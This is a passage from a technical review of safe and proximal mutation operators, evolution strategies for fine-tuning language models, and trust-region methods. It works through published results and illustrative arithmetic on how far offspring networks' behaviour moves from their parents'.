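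A cleaner test would reshape each perturbation with SM-G, rescale it to SM-R's target divergence, and compare the result with SM-R alone, so that any difference came from the reshaping. Lehman and colleagues tried combining the two operators in preliminary experiments but left the results for future work. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence for reshaping is limited to two small networks and a two-weight model.

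### Scale, tuning and harm

The largest network in these experiments had about a million weights. That was large for neuroevolution in 2018, although Such and colleagues had already evolved networks four times that size with blind mutation. The language models that Dailey and colleagues trained with an evolution strategy had 7 billion weights, about 7,000 times as many.

It isn't clear how the results would carry over to networks of that size. According to *Sparse Mutation Decompositions* (2023), the range of useful mutation strengths can become "vanishingly small" in networks with millions or billions of weights. The paper proposes breaking a mutation of all the weights into mutations of much smaller sets, and tests this on nearly a dozen image-recognition networks. If the useful range does shrink, larger networks need safe mutation more. But Gan and Isola found that larger pretrained language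 models had a greater share of helpful random perturbations, which points the other way and suggests that how a network was trained may matter as much as its size.

Lehman and colleagues used a deliberately simple algorithm and leave open whether more sophisticated ones would benefit as much. Their plots count only evaluations, so they omit the extra backward passes that SM-G needs. They also omit the preliminary runs used to choose the mutation strength. If each of those 48 runs per operator had the full limit of 100,000 evaluations in the parity task, tuning an operator could have taken up to 4.8 million evaluations, compared with at most 2 million for the 20 runs that followed.

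None of the experiments measured harm. The worst a network could do was misclassify a sequence or fail to reach the end of a maze. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) observes that such simulations often make harmful side effects impossible because they contain nothing the robot could damage. He lists the 2018 operators among methods that were not originally meant for safe exploration but that researchers might adapt for it. Their usefulness for this would depend on his stated assumption that larger changes in behaviour are more likely to go wrong.

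Lehman also proposes adding dangers to the standard tasks, such as deep holes or fragile objects in a maze. Researchers could then start with a parent that avoids the holes and count how many of its offspring fall in under each operator.

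## Proximal mutation in evolved robot controllers

Bodnar and colleagues applied SM-G-SUM, which had been used in mazes, to simulated robots that walk, hop and swim. In their method, Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (PDERL), a genetic algorithm evolves ten controllers while a separate agent learns the same task by following gradients.

The hybrid design comes from Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (ERL), which Khadka and Tumer published in 2018. The evolved controllers add their experience to a shared store, and the gradient-trained agent learns from it. The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow an action taken in a given state. Every one or ten generations, depending on the robot, the program copies the actor into the population, where it competes with the evolved controllers.

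ERL mutates a controller by adding Gaussian noise to a fraction of its weights. Its crossover builds a child from rows of weights taken from both parents. The parents may order their neurons differently, so a row that worked in one parent may receive meaningless inputs in the child. PDERL replaces both operators.

### A memory passed from parent to offspring

Each controller in PDERL keeps its latest 8,000 transitions (the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state). An offspring made by mutation inherits its parent's whole memory, and its own experience gradually replaces the oldest entries. A trial in these simulations usually lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the memory holds at least eight trials. That covers at least eight generations for the four-legged Ant, which has one trial per generation. Walker2D has five, so full-length trials would fill the memory in under two generations.

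To mutate a controller, the program applies SM-G-SUM to 256 states drawn at random from this memory. Bodnar and colleagues call this proximal mutation because the offspring's behaviour should stay close to its parent's.

The inherited memory partly fixes a weakness of the 2018 operators, which computed sensitivities only on states the parent itself had met. But proximal mutation still measures change only from the parent. It doesn't use the ancestors' actions, which are also in the memory, so it can't detect that a lineage has gradually stopped acting as its ancestors did. The sample can also miss rare situations. If eight of the 8,000 stored states show the robot about to fall, a random batch of 256 misses all eight about 77% of the time.

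### Crossover by imitation

PDERL's crossover starts from a copy of one parent and trains it to imitate both. The child's memory receives the most recent transitions from each parent in equal numbers. For every state s in it, the program asks the critic, Q, to compare the actions that parents x and y would take there, μ_x(s) and μ_y(s), and sets the child's target to the one with the higher value:

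target(s) = μ_x(s) if Q(s, μ_x(s)) > Q(s, μ_y(s)), otherwise μ_y(s)

Twelve passes of gradient descent then reduce the squared difference between the child's actions and these targets. A small extra term keeps the outputs away from the extremes of their range, where gradients vanish. If one parent would turn a joint by 0.8 and the other by 0.2, and the critic gives those actions values of 120 and 100, the child learns to turn it by about 0.8.

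The crossover controls behaviour more directly than proximal mutation does, because it repeatedly corrects the child's outputs, while SM-G-SUM never checks them. It also depends on reward, since the critic learned its values from reward. A child could match one parent or the other in every stored state and still behave unlike either over a whole trial, because one parent's actions may lead it to states where it switches to the other's.

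For ten pairs of parents on Ant, ERL's crossover regularly produced children with less than 40% of the better parent's reward. Children made by imitation generally did at least as well as their parents.

### Results on five robots

The table gives the mean final reward over five random seeds. TD3 is a strong gradient-based method that uses no evolution.

| Robot | ERL | ERL with proximal mutation | ERL with imitation crossover | PDERL (both) | TD3 |
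|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 334 | 327 | 333 | 337 | 53 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,963 | 13,668 | 11,362 | 13,522 | 11,534 |
| Hopper | 2,049 | 3,497 | 2,869 | 3,397 | 3,231 |
| Walker2D | 1,666 | 3,364 | 4,050 | 5,184 | 4,925 |
| Ant | 4,330 | 4,528 | 4,911 | 6,845 | 6,212 |

The clearest gain from proximal mutation is on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where mean reward rose by 25%, a difference of more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds. On Hopper, mean reward rose by 71%, and the standard deviation fell from 841 to 63. For Hopper, Bodnar and colleagues also changed the share of top controllers that survive each generation from ERL's published value, which could explain part of the gain. They adjusted settings for Walker2D and Ant too, but not for HalfCheetah or Swimmer. On Swimmer, the difference in reward is well within the noise.

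The results on Ant were unusual. Proximal mutation alone raised the mean by only 198, with a standard deviation of about 2,000, and the median fell from 5,164 to 3,331. Yet the two operators together raised the mean by 2,515, far more than the sum of their separate gains. One plausible reason is that the version with proximal mutation alone still used ERL's crossover, which could limit the benefit of gentler mutation by continuing to damage children.

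Behaviour can also change abruptly when the program copies the gradient-trained actor into the population, because nothing limits how much that actor differs from the controllers already there. In PDERL, these copies ranked among the elite, the top controllers that survive unchanged, about 72% of the time on HalfCheetah but only 4% of the time on Walker2D. Evolution therefore produced most of the improvement on Walker2D.

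### How far the robot's behaviour moved

Bodnar and colleagues also measured how mutation changed behaviour over whole trials. They estimated how much time parent and offspring controllers spent in each part of the state space, and compared these state-visit distributions. Unlike the divergence on recorded states, this comparison shows when a small change in one action leads the robot to very different states.

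In one example on Ant, the KL divergence between parent and offspring was 0.03 with proximal mutation and 0.53 with Gaussian mutation. For scale, two bell curves of equal width have a KL divergence of 0.03 when their centres are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and 0.53 when they are about one standard deviation apart. The proximal offspring earned a reward of 5,496, and the Gaussian offspring earned −187.

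This was a single mutation of each kind, but a test on ten parents, also on Ant, gave a similar result. Most Gaussian offspring earned rewards that were negative or close to zero, while proximal offspring often beat their parents. In Fisher's model, a small enough random step helps almost half the time, so these frequent improvements are less surprising than they sound. The test also used only one strength of each operator, and weaker Gaussian noise would have done less damage. The result therefore shows that ERL's mutation was destructive as configured, but not how much of the improvement came from reshaping the noise.

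The KL divergence rose steadily as the researchers increased the size of the proximal mutation, so a user can tune how much behaviour changes. They say that the effect of Gaussian mutation is much less predictable, but they plot KL divergence against mutation size only for proximal mutation. A mutation size that suits one robot also may not suit another. The researchers used 0.1 for four of the robots and 0.01 for Ant.

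It is unclear how the KL figures were calculated. The paper's plots of state visits use only the first two of the numbers that describe the robot's state. If the KL divergence uses only the same two, it misses any change in the others.

Using such a measure as a safety limit is risky, because a small shift in the states a robot visits can go with a large change in outcome, for better or worse. On Ant, the proximal offspring scored about 600 more than its parent, a gain of roughly 12%, at a KL divergence of only 0.03. Some of this gain may be luck, since rewards on Ant vary a lot from trial to trial. Suppose a parent spends 0.1% of its time in a dangerous state and its offspring spends 1%, with the rest of the time distributed as before. Time in the dangerous state has grown tenfold, but the KL divergence is about 0.007 in one direction and 0.014 in the other, less than half the figure for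 the proximal offspring on Ant.

### Mutation that follows the reward

Gangwani and Peng (2017), in *Policy Optimization by Genetic Distillation*, had already replaced random mutation with gradient-based training. In their method, genetic policy optimization, a controller first attempts the task, and a standard algorithm then updates it to make the actions that turned out well more likely. The updated controller is the mutant. Unlike in SM-G, the gradient is that of the reward, and it sets the direction of the change.

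The controllers output a probability distribution over actions. PPO, one of the two algorithms they tried, also penalises each update in proportion to the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one. The program adjusts the weight of the penalty according to how far recent updates moved the distribution. This discourages large changes without forbidding them, because a big enough expected gain can outweigh the penalty.

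Gangwani and Peng evolved eight controllers for 12 rounds on nine locomotion tasks, with eight seeds each. Their method beat the best of eight independently trained PPO controllers on eight of the nine tasks. On seven tasks, it also had a higher mean than a single PPO controller trained on all the data, although some of these leads were small. Part of the improvement comes from their crossover, which also trains the child by imitation. They tested versions without crossover, without selection by reward and without shared data, but every version used gradient mutation, so the experiments don't show how much better it is than random mutation.

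The results also don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. The other algorithm, A2C, has no such penalty and scored lower than PPO on all nine tasks, but it also takes only one gradient step per batch of data, while PPO takes ten.

Bodnar and colleagues object that mutation by reward gradient gives up an advantage of random search, which is less likely to get stuck at a solution that no small step improves. That seems right about the mutation itself, though PDERL gets much of its own progress from a gradient-trained agent. Proximal mutation uses reward only in selection, whereas in genetic policy optimization each mutation also pushes towards reward, including any reward the task gives for behaviour its designers didn't want.

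### Later uses of gradient-scaled mutation

Several later methods also divide noise by sensitivity, usually as one part of a larger system. *Neural Architecture Evolution in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2019) alternates SM-G-SUM with an operator that enlarges the network, then trains every mutated controller with TD3. A controller may therefore be much further from its parent when it is evaluated than it was just after mutation.

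Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed which states are used to compute the sensitivities. Their tasks give a reward for progress and a separate cost for unsafe events, such as touching a hazard. The program stores the states in which the agent incurred a cost and computes sensitivities from those alone. It also sets a minimum value for the sensitivities, which they say improves performance. From time to time it makes mutated copies of the agent and keeps those with at least as much reward as the agent and no more cost. It then picks the copy that least often breaks a few hand-written rules, such as one requiring a robot to turn or reverse when a hazard is close in front of it.

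Over ten seeds, the full method earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO at a much lower cost. When the researchers instead computed the sensitivities on arbitrary states, as in the 2018 operators, the agent earned less reward than PPO at a higher cost. This is direct evidence that preserving behaviour in general does not necessarily reduce harm. The result is also slightly puzzling, because an agent that is replaced only by mutants at least as good on both measures should never fall behind. Perhaps the trials spent on mutants used up training time, or a few lucky trials made worse mutants look better.

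Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar operator into PDERL to control a simulated Cessna Citation II. They calculate sensitivities using moments just before the aircraft nears a stall (an angle of attack above 11 degrees) or rolls past 60 degrees. The evolved controllers tracked the commanded attitude better than TD3 in nine of ten test cases, which included iced wings and a damaged elevator. The exception was a jammed rudder. Since the method adds a population and imitation crossover as well as the new mutation, this comparison doesn't isolate the mutation's contribution. Gavra and van Kampen state that their operator only discourages unsafe exploration and does not guarantee safety.

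The two papers explain the same division in opposite ways. Marchesini and colleagues say it leads the agent to try different actions near unsafe states, while Gavra and van Kampen say it makes the network change less in directions that could lead to danger.

The arithmetic mostly supports Gavra and van Kampen. Suppose weight a affects a robot's steering only near hazards and weight b only in the open, each with a slope of 10. Computed on hazard states, a's sensitivity is 10 and b's is zero, which a minimum sensitivity might raise to 0.1. Dividing a raw perturbation of 0.01 by each sensitivity then changes the steering by 0.01 near hazards and by 1 in the open. The offspring therefore behaves much like its parent near hazards, which is good if the parent avoids them and bad if it drives into them. This makes the benefit Marchesini and colleagues measured harder to explain, because their stored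 states are ones where the agent had got into trouble.

Other researchers mutate behaviour differently in *ERL-Re²*. The controllers share a network that processes the state, and each has its own small set of weights that turns the result into actions. Mutation perturbs the weights behind particular actions. This mutation outperformed ERL's in an ablation, but the ablation did not compare it with proximal mutation.

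A short search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that uses proximal or SM-G mutation. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025), which combines a genetic algorithm with PPO, went back to adding plain random noise and uses elitism to protect its best controllers from bad mutations. In *Proximal Policy Optimization with Evolutionary Mutations*, Czworkowski, Hornish and Yasin (2026) use KL divergence to force change rather than limit it. When the divergence between the current controller and a moving average of its predecessors becomes too small, their program takes this as a sign of stagnation and mutates the weights.

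## Evolution strategies without a safe mutation operator

Evolution strategies now fine-tune language models surprisingly well without a safe mutation operator, by adding Gaussian noise to every weight. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 30 offspring per generation were enough to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 31.2% to 66.8% on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used gradient-based reinforcement learning method, reached 54.2% at best.

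One possible explanation is that ES moves the parent to a region where perturbation does little damage. Another is that ES can learn from offspring that don't work. There is evidence for both.

### The average reward of a cloud of networks

The team that proposed safe mutation also studied plain ES. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argue that ES raises the average reward of the whole cloud of perturbed networks, which can differ from the reward of the parent at its centre. This average is the smoothed objective

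F_σ(θ) = E[ R(θ + σε) ]

where R is the reward and E is the average over all Gaussian perturbations ε. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, note that weighting each perturbation by its raw reward, averaging, and dividing by σ gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of F_σ. Using z-scores instead mainly changes the length of the step.

Suppose a network has one weight, and its reward has two bell-shaped peaks far apart. One is 10 high with a width (standard deviation) of 0.1, and the other is 5 high with a width of 1. Smoothing lowers a peak of height h and width w to

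h · w / √(w² + σ²)

At σ = 0.02, the narrow peak has a smoothed height of 9.8 and the broad peak 5.0, so the narrow peak is still better. At σ = 0.5, the heights are 2.0 and 4.5, so the broad peak is better. The order switches at about σ = 0.18. With more weights, smoothing lowers narrow peaks more, because the reduction applies once per weight. If the peaks had these widths in each of 100 weights, the broad peak would already be better at σ = 0.02, with a smoothed height of 4.9 against 1.4. But an ES climbs from wherever it starts, so it may never reach the better peak.

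Lehman and colleagues ran ES on several two-dimensional landscapes. In one, the reward rises along a path that gets steadily narrower. With σ = 0.12, ES stopped partway, because further along too many offspring would have fallen off the path. Finite differences, which estimates the slope from tiny perturbations, followed the path to its end.

Another landscape is a round hill with a hole at its summit, where the reward is zero. With σ = 0.16, ES placed the parent in the middle of the hole, so the parent earned no reward even though its offspring did well on average. People normally keep the parent and discard the offspring, so the parent itself still needs testing even when its offspring score well.

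### Why smoothing favours robust networks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, use a Taylor expansion to show what smoothing adds. They write it for a loss, but in terms of reward it is

F_σ(θ) ≈ R(θ) − (σ²/2) · tr Q

where tr Q adds up how sharply the reward curves downwards along each weight. Of two networks with equal reward, the one on the flatter peak has the higher smoothed objective.

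Two networks can behave identically and still differ in this respect, as a small version of one of their examples shows. A network multiplies its input by a weight y and then by z, and the task requires yz = 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both solve it. Adding 0.1 to both weights changes the product to 1.21 in the first network and to 2.02 in the second. The total curvature is y² + z², which is 2 in the first and about 100 in the second.

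At (10, 0.1), SM-G would limit the change in the output by shrinking the change to z. ES with a large enough σ instead moves the parent towards balanced weights, where the output is not so sensitive to either weight. Ordinary gradient descent leaves the imbalance almost unchanged. The pull towards balance in ES is proportional to σ², so it is 10,000 times weaker at σ = 0.001, the value used for language models, than at σ = 0.1.

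Zhang and colleagues proved that a method closely related to ES approaches the flattest solution, but the proof covers only convex losses, which neural networks rarely have. They also estimated the curvature while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model, and found that it fell.

### Perturbing a simulated humanoid

Lehman and colleagues tested for robustness in networks of about 167,000 weights that control a simulated walking humanoid. They compared ES with the genetic algorithm from Such and colleagues and with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a gradient-based method that limits how much each update changes the controller's action probabilities.

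They took ten networks from each method, all with a reward of about 6,000, which is enough for a competent walk. They made 1,000 perturbed copies of each network at σ = 0.02 and ran each copy 100 times. The robustness score was the median copy's reward divided by the original network's reward. Networks from ES scored significantly higher than those from either of the other two methods (p < 0.01).

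ES had trained with σ = 0.02, which gave its networks an advantage in this test. The genetic algorithm could not use that value because too few offspring matched or improved on their parents. It had used σ = 0.00224, about a ninth as large, but its networks were less robust than those from ES even when the researchers perturbed them by that smaller amount.

Networks from TRPO were more robust than those from the genetic algorithm, although TRPO never perturbs weights at random. Something besides the smoothed objective must also affect robustness. Weight size may be one factor, because a perturbation of 0.02 matters less to a network with larger weights, and the comparison did not correct for this. TRPO capped the KL divergence of each update at 0.1, so limiting the change in behaviour per update was not enough to make networks as robust as those from ES.

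These tests concern changes to the weights. Lehman and colleagues speculate that such networks might also cope better with noise in the environment, but they did not test this. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* argues that ES is also less prone to exploiting flaws in the reward, because a network that has found an exploit rarely has neighbours that score well. This argument does not apply to exploits that survive perturbation, since the smoothed objective favours them as much as it would a legitimate solution.

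### Rewarding offspring for behaving differently

The same method can optimise other properties of the cloud. *Evolvability ES* (2019) rewards diversity in the offspring's behaviour instead of performance on a task. One version maximises the variance of a measured behaviour, such as where a simulated robot ends up. If four offspring finish at −3, −1, 1 and 3 metres, their squared distances from the average are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the update moves the parent towards the perturbations that sent the robot far in either direction. After training, random perturbations of a single parent can produce robots that walk left and others that walk right.

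Safe mutation aims to limit how far the offspring's behaviour moves from the parent's, which is almost the opposite of seeking diverse offspring. Diversity alone does not make offspring useful, so *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) looks for a parent whose offspring are both diverse and good at the task.

### When every offspring scores below its parent

Dailey and colleagues found that most offspring did not perform about as well as their parent, which is evidence against the idea that ES keeps language models in regions where perturbation does little harm. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B for 500 updates on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles and, separately, on Countdown. Each update used 30 offspring with σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. They scored the parent and every offspring on the same 800 problems.

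At first, a substantial share of offspring beat the parent. Partway through training, that share fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with OLMo 2 7B on Sudoku. It also happened with a 60,000-weight network that started from random weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits, using 16 offspring and σ = 0.04. So the effect does not depend on pretraining or on having billions of weights.

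The effect was strongest when every network attempted the same large set of problems. With fewer problems, scores are noisier and some offspring can beat the parent by luck, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the perturbation was an improvement.

The result is consistent with the smoothed objective. In the approximation above, the offspring's average reward is (σ²/2) · tr Q below the parent's. An update that raises the parent's reward by 10 points and this gap by 6 still raises the offspring's average by 4. ES can therefore favour the more robust of two equally good networks and still produce a parent that is much better than its offspring. Fisher's geometric model also suggests that fewer perturbations will help as a network improves. Dailey and colleagues did not directly test robustness in language models, which would require comparing ES with GRPO at equal reward. Lehman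 and colleagues made a similar equal-reward comparison for the humanoid.

### How harmful perturbations reveal a useful direction

Suppose a parent scores 100, and raising one weight by σ adds 2 points while lowering it by σ subtracts 2. Each perturbation also changes many other weights, which lowers every offspring's score by about 20 points. Of four offspring, the two that raise the useful weight score 82 and the two that lower it score 78.

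All four score much worse than the parent, but their mean is 80, so their z-scores are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Subtracting the mean removes the shared loss of 20 points, and the update raises the useful weight by α.

The shared loss is nearly equal across offspring because, with billions of weights, random perturbations have almost exactly the same length. For 7 billion weights, their lengths typically vary by less than a thousandth of a percent. The losses are most nearly equal when the curvature is spread over many directions. If a few directions were extremely sensitive, the loss would vary from one offspring to the next and could hide the 2-point difference.

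The other weights still change in the update, but much less than in any one offspring. Their perturbations have no consistent relation to the z-scores, so they partly cancel in the average. With 30 offspring, the average is about 1/√30, or 18%, as large as a single perturbation. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it falls to about a thirtieth. The useful weight's movement does not shrink, because good offspring tend to have raised that weight and bad ones to have lowered it.

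The step size reduces the damage further. In the language-model runs, α was half of σ, so the random part of the update was about 11 times shorter than a perturbation and did about 120 times less damage. In the example, with 30 offspring, the parent would gain an expected 1 point from the useful weight and lose about 0.17 points from all the others, a net improvement of about 0.8 points.

In general, Dailey and colleagues estimate the expected change in the parent's reward as

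ΔR ≈ αρ|g| − (α²/2N) · tr Q

|g| is the steepness of the reward's slope at the parent, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the offspring's rewards and how far they moved up that slope. The example assumes ρ = 1. Doubling α doubles the gain but quadruples the damage, and in the example the update would stop helping at α = 0.003.

The researchers also checked whether rewards at large perturbations predict rewards at small ones. They took 300 random directions from saved stages of training and tried each at nine perturbation sizes. Directions that did relatively well at one size mostly did relatively well at others, including sizes at which every offspring was worse than the parent.

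A separate run used only the best of 30 offspring each time, shrinking its perturbation to the length of a usual update and moving the parent by that amount. This also worked, but less well than averaging. If the rewards are normally distributed, the model implies that the shrunken best perturbation contains only about 37% as much useful movement as the averaged update.

### Why smaller perturbations learn less

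Dailey and colleagues tried training on Sudoku with σ small enough for some offspring to improve on the parent. At σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025, more offspring beat the parent, but training made much less progress.

The reason is noise. A tiny change in the weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, even though the models always chose their most probable next token and sampling therefore added no randomness. The noise from these flips doesn't fall much as σ shrinks, but the differences that reveal a useful direction do. Very large perturbations also fail, because curvature hides those differences.

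At the best σ in their model, the average offspring's reward can be several standard deviations below the parent's. If 100 directions are equally curved and the slope accounts for little of the variation in reward, the gap is about five standard deviations. A well-tuned ES should then produce almost no offspring better than the parent.

An operator that keeps offspring close to their parent by shrinking the perturbation could therefore slow ES down. Reshaping the perturbation, as SM-G does, might still help by reducing the damage from sensitive weights without shrinking the changes to other weights. Dailey and colleagues did not test this.

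### Limiting the update

A genetic algorithm keeps individual offspring, so each perturbation it selects enters the population at full size and has to work. In ES, the distance the parent moves in each update depends on α and N, not on σ. With the settings for Qwen 2.5 7B, that distance is about 7.6 in weight space, compared with about 84 for each offspring. Preserving the parent's abilities therefore means limiting the update rather than the perturbations.

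The difference in behaviour should be even larger. Ba and colleagues show that, for small perturbations, the expected KL divergence between the offspring's outputs and the parent's is proportional to σ². By the same rule, the random part of an update should cause about 1/120 as much divergence as a single perturbation, although movement in the useful direction adds to the total.

Converting the rewards to z-scores already fixes the length of the update in weight space at about α√(d/N), almost regardless of their original values. This prevents unusually long steps, but it also prevents short ones, so the parent would move just as far if the rewards were only noise.

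*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how z-scoring rewards can go wrong. With two offspring and unequal rewards, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so a small difference in reward counts as much as a large one. When rewards only marked answers right or wrong, runs with two offspring collapsed, but they recovered when the researchers turned off the z-scores. This suggests that the updates caused the collapse, not the perturbations. Raw rewards may also have made the steps shorter overall, which would still point to the updates as the cause.

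*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct ES is ineffective and unstable in language models because the number of offspring grows far more slowly than the number of weights. It proposes searching a much smaller space that contains directions relevant to the task. Dailey and colleagues agree that almost all of each update is irrelevant movement, but they dispute that this prevents learning. When they repeated single updates with different population sizes on Sudoku, the average gain levelled off at around 30 offspring, even though larger populations would have cancelled more of the irrelevant movement. In a single update, then, that movement reduces the training reward only slightly. It could still damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure, especially as it accumulates over hundreds of updates.

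Discarding the offspring also does not make them safe while they run. A bad offspring in a Sudoku run only gives wrong answers, but one that controls a physical robot could break something before the program discards it. Limits on perturbations would still matter for robots, even if they slowed learning.

If the offspring can do no harm, a program could let them vary widely and compare only the old parent with the new one on recorded states. That takes one comparison per generation instead of 30. If the two parents' behaviour differs too much, the program can shorten the update while keeping the direction estimated from the offspring.

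## Trust regions in evolution strategies

An evolution strategy discards its offspring, so preserving the parent's abilities depends on limiting the update. Several methods do this with a trust region, an idea borrowed from reinforcement learning. The trust region can restrict how far the network's actions change, how far the search distribution moves, or how far a single perturbation reaches. Tightly limiting one can leave the others almost unconstrained.

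### A limit on actions

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO for networks that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. These probabilities are the network's policy. In each round, the program runs the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average choice in that state. It then looks for a new policy that makes advantageous actions more likely.

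To predict the new policy's reward without running it, the program assumes that the robot will visit the same states as before. This works for small changes but can fail badly for large ones, because different actions lead to different states. TRPO therefore solves

maximise L(θ_new), subject to average KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ

where L is the predicted reward, π_old and π_new are the two policies, and the average runs over the states the old policy visited. The researchers set δ to 0.01 nats in all their experiments with simulated robots.

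Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions, one with an advantage of +1 and the other with −1. A KL limit of 0.01 nats lets the probability of the better action rise from 0.5 to about 0.57. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which starts from the same kind of constraint for language models, cites the general rule behind this figure, Pinsker's inequality. Under this rule, the probabilities of any event under two distributions differ by at most √(KL/2), which is about 7 percentage points at 0.01 nats.

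Schulman and colleagues also proved that the true reward never falls if the program maximises L minus a penalty, assuming it knows the advantages exactly. The penalty is the largest KL divergence in any state, multiplied by

C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. If every state were like the one in the example, the guaranteed method would raise the better action's probability from 0.5 to only about 0.501 per round. TRPO takes a step more than 50 times as long, but without the guarantee.

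TRPO limits the average KL divergence instead of the largest, because enforcing a separate constraint in every state is impractical. The average can be as low as 0.01 nats even when the divergence is 1 nat in one state out of a hundred.

TRPO computes the direction of each update from gradients, then uses a line search to choose the step size. SM-R also uses a line search on recorded states, but it aims for a set amount of change in the network's behaviour, whereas TRPO only sets an upper limit.

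TRPO learned to make a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker move forward. A similar method that used a fixed penalty instead of a limit failed to do this with the hopper or walker, even at the best of several step sizes. A stricter version of TRPO limited the largest KL divergence instead of the average. Only a pole-balancing task was small enough to test it on, and it learned somewhat more slowly there than the average version. These results support using the limit to choose step sizes. The limit helps keep predictions of reward reliable but doesn't account for harm, so a later method, constrained policy optimization, added a separate limit on expected cost.

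### Limits on the search distribution

In an ES, the search distribution plays the part of the policy: the program draws weights from it instead of actions. If it is a Gaussian with a fixed width σ in every direction, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is

KL = |Δθ|² / (2σ²)

where |Δθ| is the distance the parent moves in weight space. Moving one weight by σ costs half a nat.

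Model-based Relative Entropy Stochastic Search (MORE), a method from 2015, puts a hard limit on this divergence. It fits a quadratic surface to the rewards of the sampled candidates, then calculates which Gaussian within the limit has the highest predicted reward. Without a limit, the Gaussian would shrink to a single point at the top of the fitted surface, and exploration would stop. A second constraint also protects exploration by keeping the distribution's spread above a minimum.

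In *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control*, Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2022) replaced the method's single limit with separate limits for the centre and the width, so that the centre could move quickly while the width changed slowly. Under a single limit, halving the width along one weight uses up about 0.32 nats, as much as moving the centre by 0.8σ. They also wanted the candidates tried during training to perform well, which matters when each one runs on a real robot. The method suits small problems, because it fits a quadratic surface, which for a million weights has about 500 billion coefficients.

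Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) introduced TRES in *Trust Region Evolution Strategies* to get more out of each batch of offspring. A standard ES makes one update per batch, while TRES makes 15 small updates from the same results. After the first update, the offspring no longer come from the current search distribution, so the program reweights them. For each network weight, it calculates how much more or less likely the offspring's value is under the new distribution than under the old one. If σ = 1 and the centre moves from 0 to 0.5, a value of +1 becomes 1.45 times as likely and a value of −1 about half as likely.

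The correction is only approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the centre moves. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee like TRPO's by treating the weights as a sequence of choices, much as TRPO treats a robot's successive actions. The penalty depends on the largest KL divergence for any single weight, and its coefficient is 2εd(d + 1), with ε again the largest advantage. For a controller with d = 102 weights, that is about 21,000 times ε. As in TRPO, this penalty would make the steps tiny, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a limit on the divergence. At fixed σ, this limit caps how far any one weight may move.

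The algorithm they ran only encourages updates to stay within such a cap. It clips each likelihood ratio to the range from 1 − λ to 1 + λ, which removes the incentive to push the ratio further. The best value was λ = 14. A ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit of −13 has no effect. The upper limit matters only when a sampled value becomes more than 15 times as likely as before. With Gaussian noise of fixed width, that can happen only to values more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old centre, which are about 2% of samples. The number and size of the updates probably did more than the clip to limit how far the centre moved. Still, other values of λ gave worse results on the one robot for which the researchers varied it.

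They trained linear controllers for five simulated tasks, with six random seeds each. The table gives the average number of simulation steps needed to reach a target reward.

| Task | ES | TRES | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 450,000 | 240,000 | 440,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.7 million | 980,000 | 1.2 million |
| Walker2d | 12 million | 3.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Ant | 15 million | 13 million | 10 million |
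| Inverted double pendulum | 880,000 | 600,000 | 1.9 million |

TRES needed fewer steps than ES on every task, though only about 13% fewer on Ant. The results show that reusing offspring helps, but they don't separate the benefit of the limit from the benefit of the extra updates. They also come from very small controllers.

### A limit that grows with the signal

*Signal-Adaptive Trust Regions for Gradient-Free Optimization of Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a trust region to networks whose units either fire or stay silent. SM-G would not work directly on such units because they have no useful slopes, but an ES doesn't need slopes.

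Their starting point is an earlier method, Evolving Connectivity (EC), which evolves connections that are either present or absent. Each possible connection i has a probability ρᵢ of being present, and these probabilities form the search distribution. The program draws a population of networks, ranks them by reward and converts the ranks to scores between −½ and ½. For each connection, it then calculates

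gᵢ = average of score × (θᵢ − ρᵢ)

where θᵢ is 1 if a network has the connection and 0 if it doesn't. A positive gᵢ means that networks with the connection tended to do better. EC adds ηgᵢ to the probability, with a learning rate η of 0.15.

The same change in probability can be a small or a large change in distribution. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.51 costs 0.0002 nats, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 costs 0.0031, about 16 times as much. The new method, SATR, therefore limits the KL divergence for each connection separately, and makes the limit proportional to the square of gᵢ:

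KLᵢ ≤ δgᵢ²

For small steps, the best update within these limits has a simple formula:

Δρᵢ = η √(ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)) gᵢ, with η = √(2δ)

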